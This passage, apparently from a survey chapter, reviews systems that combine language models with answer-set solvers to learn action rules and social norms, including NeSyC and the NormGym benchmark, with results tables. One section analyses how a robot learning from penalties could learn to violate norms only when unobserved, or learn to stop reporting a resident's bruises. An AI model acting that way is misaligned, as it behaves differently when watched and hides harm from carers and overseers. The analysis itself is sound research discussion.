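LLM2LAS, a system from 2025, prepares the whole learning task for ILASP. A language model turns a short story into predicates, and a second step writes the mode declarations and the examples. People supply only two lines of background knowledge. The researchers tested it on bAbI, a collection from 2015 with 20 types of question about simple, computer-generated stories. The first version used a hand-built parser to write the declarations and handled 13 of the 20 types. Replacing the parser with a language model raised this to 15, and adding background knowledge raised it to 17. According to Rader and Russo, the hypothesis space for the other three was still too large for ILASP.

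Generating the vocabulary automatically therefore brings back the problem of too many candidate rules. If asked what might matter when a robot takes someone's insulin, a language model could list 200 conditions, far too many for ILASP to list all the candidate rules that combine them. The model would have to select the relevant conditions. This is easy in bAbI, because its stories are short and contain few irrelevant details, but harder in a care home, where a room contains thousands of details and few of them bear on any norm.

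Language models may be more useful for critiquing an existing vocabulary. The designers of ALMI needed to notice that an unconscious person cannot assent. A language model might well point this out if shown the fall rule and asked what could go wrong, and a person could then decide whether to add the predicate.

### Proposing rules for a solver to test

If a language model writes the rules itself, it doesn't need a list of candidate rules. GPT-ASP (2023) does this in stages for logic puzzles. It writes the constants first, then the predicates, then rules that generate possible solutions, and finally constraints that remove the wrong ones. Later systems send the rules to the solver clingo and return its error messages to the model. DSPy-ASP (2024) allows three rounds of correction and improved accuracy on spatial puzzles by up to 50% over asking the model directly, though it also used hand-written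 rules.

Models of that period often wrote faulty ASP, partly because their training data contained much less of it than of languages such as Python. In one 2025 test, the prompt included every rule the model needed, and most errors came from copying those rules incorrectly. Mazzotta and Ricca also concluded in 2025 that generating ASP programs fully automatically was still difficult. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

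A program can run without errors and still express the wrong norm, and Clingo's error messages show only whether it runs. LLM-ARC (2024) also tests what the program means, for example by checking that a statement holds in every answer set, but the language model writes these tests as well. If the model wrongly treats a confused resident's "yes" as consent, the rule and the test will probably contain the same mistake and the test will pass, so a better test needs evidence from outside the model.

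### Learning from actions that fail

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NESYC*, take that evidence from a robot's own experience. Their system, NeSyC, learns when an action is possible and what it changes. It works in a loop:

1. People supply a few recorded episodes, about 7% as many as the later test episodes. Each record contains what the robot observed, what it did, whether the action worked and what it observed next.
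2. A language model translates each record into a ground rule. Actions that worked become positive examples and actions that failed become negative ones.
3. The model receives these examples in random batches, writes background knowledge and proposes general rules.
4. Clingo tests the rules on all the examples and gives them a score. The model revises the rules in response, and after a fixed number of rounds the system keeps the best set.
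5. Clingo uses the rules to plan, and the robot carries out the plan. If an action fails, the system adds the new experience to its examples and revises the rules again. Examples from the current environment receive more weight than older ones.

In step 3, the prompt leads the model through a test of generality from ILP. One rule is more general than another if replacing its variables turns it into part of the other. For example, "X can be grasped if X is near" is more general than "the cup can be grasped if the cup is near and light". With an ordinary prompt instead, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 82.9% to 41.5%.

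The score in step 4 is

score = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the first rate is the share of successful actions that the rules allow and the second is the share of failed actions that they allow. Rules that permit everything score 1 − 1 = 0. This avoids the weakness that F1 showed in the access-control task. On this measure, both of FastLAS's policies there would score only about 0.46.

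Choi and colleagues tested NeSyC on two collections of household tasks (ALFWorld and VirtualHome), a simplified Minecraft and a simulated robot arm (RLBench). They compared it with AutoGen, in which several language-model agents work together, and with CLMASP, which combines a language model with ASP rules written by an expert. All three systems used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the table, the first percentage is the share of tasks completed when the environment stayed the same, and the second is the share completed when objects, goals and the conditions for actions changed unpredictably.

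| Benchmark | NeSyC | AutoGen | CLMASP | Reported gain over AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 82.9 / 70.7 | 58.5 / 30.9 | 88.5 / 23.8 | 33.6 |
| VirtualHome | 82.3 / 77.5 | 44.3 / 18.9 | 76.4 / 0.0 | 43.9 |
| Minecraft | 92.2 / 87.8 | 51.1 / 25.6 | 94.4 / 48.9 | 53.7 |
| RLBench | 85.5 / 79.0 | 43.3 / 21.7 | 94.5 / 0.0 | 52.6 |

The gains are in percentage points, averaged over these two settings and an intermediate one. Calculated from the paper's success rates, the gains are 30.6 points for ALFWorld and 44.3 for VirtualHome, so the reported figures for those two are slightly off. The expert's rules usually did best while nothing changed, but they failed badly once the world no longer matched them. NeSyC's performance fell much less because it could rewrite its rules.

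The method depends on a capable model. Revision raised the success rate from 64.2% to 90.2% with GPT-4o, but lowered it from 43.9% to 40.2% with Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, because the rules kept conflicting. All seven models compared date from 2023 or 2024, so small models may have improved since.

The researchers also had a real robot arm tidy a desk that held blocks from a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its experience from simulation did not include picking up such blocks. It failed at first, revised its rules and then completed the task. When objects moved during the task and the language model judged only whether each action had worked, the robot succeeded in 11.1% of runs. Success rose to 44.4% when the model also described what had gone wrong, and to 55.6% when a person described it instead. Adding corrected examples lowered the model's rate to 33.3% but raised the person's to 66.7%.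 These percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so there were probably nine runs per condition, and a difference of 11 points is a single run.

### When a forbidden action succeeds

NeSyC learns which actions can be carried out, and these usually include forbidden ones. If Hal takes Dave's insulin with its gripper, NeSyC would record a success and store the case as evidence that the action is available. For the same loop to learn norms, a designer would have to change the labels so that an action counts as negative when a teacher judges it wrong or somebody objects to it.

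Objections are a less complete signal than physical failures, because people do not notice every violation or object to every one they notice. Suppose a robot performs 900 acceptable actions and 100 violations, and people object to 20 of the violations. The learner treats the other 80 as positive examples. The correct norm allows 900 of the 980 positive examples and none of the 20 negative ones, so it scores 0.92, far better than a norm that permits everything. If the missing objections are random, the learner can probably still find the correct norm.

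People's failures to object may not be random. If people object only when a nurse is in the room, a rule that forbids the violations only in front of a nurse fits every example. It therefore scores a perfect 1, higher than the correct norm, and the robot would learn it instead. A teacher who reviews recordings of unobserved actions could correct this, but that would require many more verdicts.

Penalties also reflect whatever the group happens to punish. If staff scold a robot for reporting a resident's bruises, a learner that treats scolding as its error signal will learn not to report bruises.

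### Inferring a group's norm from penalties

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn norms from such penalties. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place where there are five to nine other agents, and has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community enforces one hidden norm. Breaking it is physically possible, but the offender immediately receives a red "X" that everyone can see.

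The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms so that a model could not simply recall them from its training. Some ban agents from a marked area or door. Others prescribe when an agent may move, how a queue must bend or which group may use which seats. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and revise a written guess about the norm. In the tests that follow, it must use its final guess without further learning. The newcomer passes a test only if it completes both errands without violating the norm, and taking the shortest route always violates it.

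| Who controlled the newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models (2024 to 2026) | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 4.0% |
| People, best attempt per norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| A conventional planner, given the norm | 100% | 100% |

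The human figure is generous because it counts only the best of about four attempts per norm, with 50 people each trying two of 25 norms. Li and colleagues included it mainly to show that people can solve the tasks. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because its success rate doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than being unable to follow it.

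The models' guesses improved during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the agents kept committing violations. The models learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties and almost nothing from behaviour that went unpunished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed norm without penalty. The model changed its guess only after it was penalised itself.

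The design of the test may explain part of this weakness. The prompt kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so older evidence of permitted behaviour disappeared. But this loss of evidence cannot explain that run, because the prompt held roughly 30 counterexamples at any time, about three from each of the last ten steps.

The models were better at ignoring irrelevant habits than the newcomer in the apple game, which adopted several false norms from coincidences. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly, the researchers gave all the other agents an extra, meaningless habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight.

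Fine-tuning helped only a little. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from 2025, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions worked best, raising success from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

NormGym leaves out much of what a care robot would face. It supplies an exact description of the scene with each picture, so it is a weak test of perception. Its penalties are immediate, public and always correct. Its norms are also unfamiliar by design, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about privacy and consent. Other benchmarks that Li and colleagues discuss, such as Social IQA and NormAct, test familiar social knowledge.

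### Whether the solver is still needed

Defenders of symbolic learning could cite the 173 moves as a reason to use a solver. In NormGym, a single unpunished move refutes a supposed prohibition, so a solver that stored every move would have rejected the guess at once. With up to ten agents over 200 steps, it could have up to 2,000 judged moves, compared with Hal's six verdicts about insulin. Li and colleagues did not test this combination, and someone would still have to supply predicates for zigzag queues and seating rights.

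NeSyC gives more direct evidence that a solver helps. When Choi and colleagues replaced the solver's planning with their best prompting method, success on ALFWorld fell from 82.9% to 71.5% in the stable environment and from 70.7% to 27.6% in the most changeable one. NormGym also suggests that a solver helps, since the conventional planner never broke a norm it had been given, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one test in eleven even when it had the norm.

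Solvers can also explain a decision. In 2023, Eiter and colleagues extended ASP-VQA to find the smallest change to a scene that would alter the answer. A robot with this ability could tell a resident that it would have discussed her test results if the visitor had left the room.

Critics can object that the solver checks rules only against the examples as the language model translated them. In NeSyC, a language model translates the experience, writes the background knowledge for the check and proposes the rules. Suppose it interprets "if you must" as consent. An occasional mistake of this kind will give similar cases conflicting verdicts and lower the score. But if the model makes the mistake every time and no teacher objects, the rule "enter if the resident consents" will fit all the examples. The rule will also look right to anyone who reads it, as in the reasoning shortcuts of task-trained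 networks, so users can't find the mistake by reading the rule and have to trust the translation.

People can estimate the translator's error rate by checking a random sample of its translations. If carers check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This estimate applies only to new scenes that resemble the ones they checked.

Another criticism is that the rules may be redundant, because a model that can recognise distress, consent and privacy may also be able to tell whether the robot should leave the room. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.7% of its tests when given the norm in plain words and no solver. Strict rules can also reduce the number of individual goals a system achieves. In the stable version of ALFWorld, the best prompting method achieved 89.8% of these goals, compared with 83.5% for NeSyC with its solver, although NeSyC completed more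 whole tasks.

How much the rules add depends on their predicates. The disclosure norm adds something substantial because it combines conditions that a nurse can check separately. If the translator instead supplies a predicate such as `harmful`, that predicate already contains the moral judgement, and the rule "forbidden if harmful" adds almost nothing.
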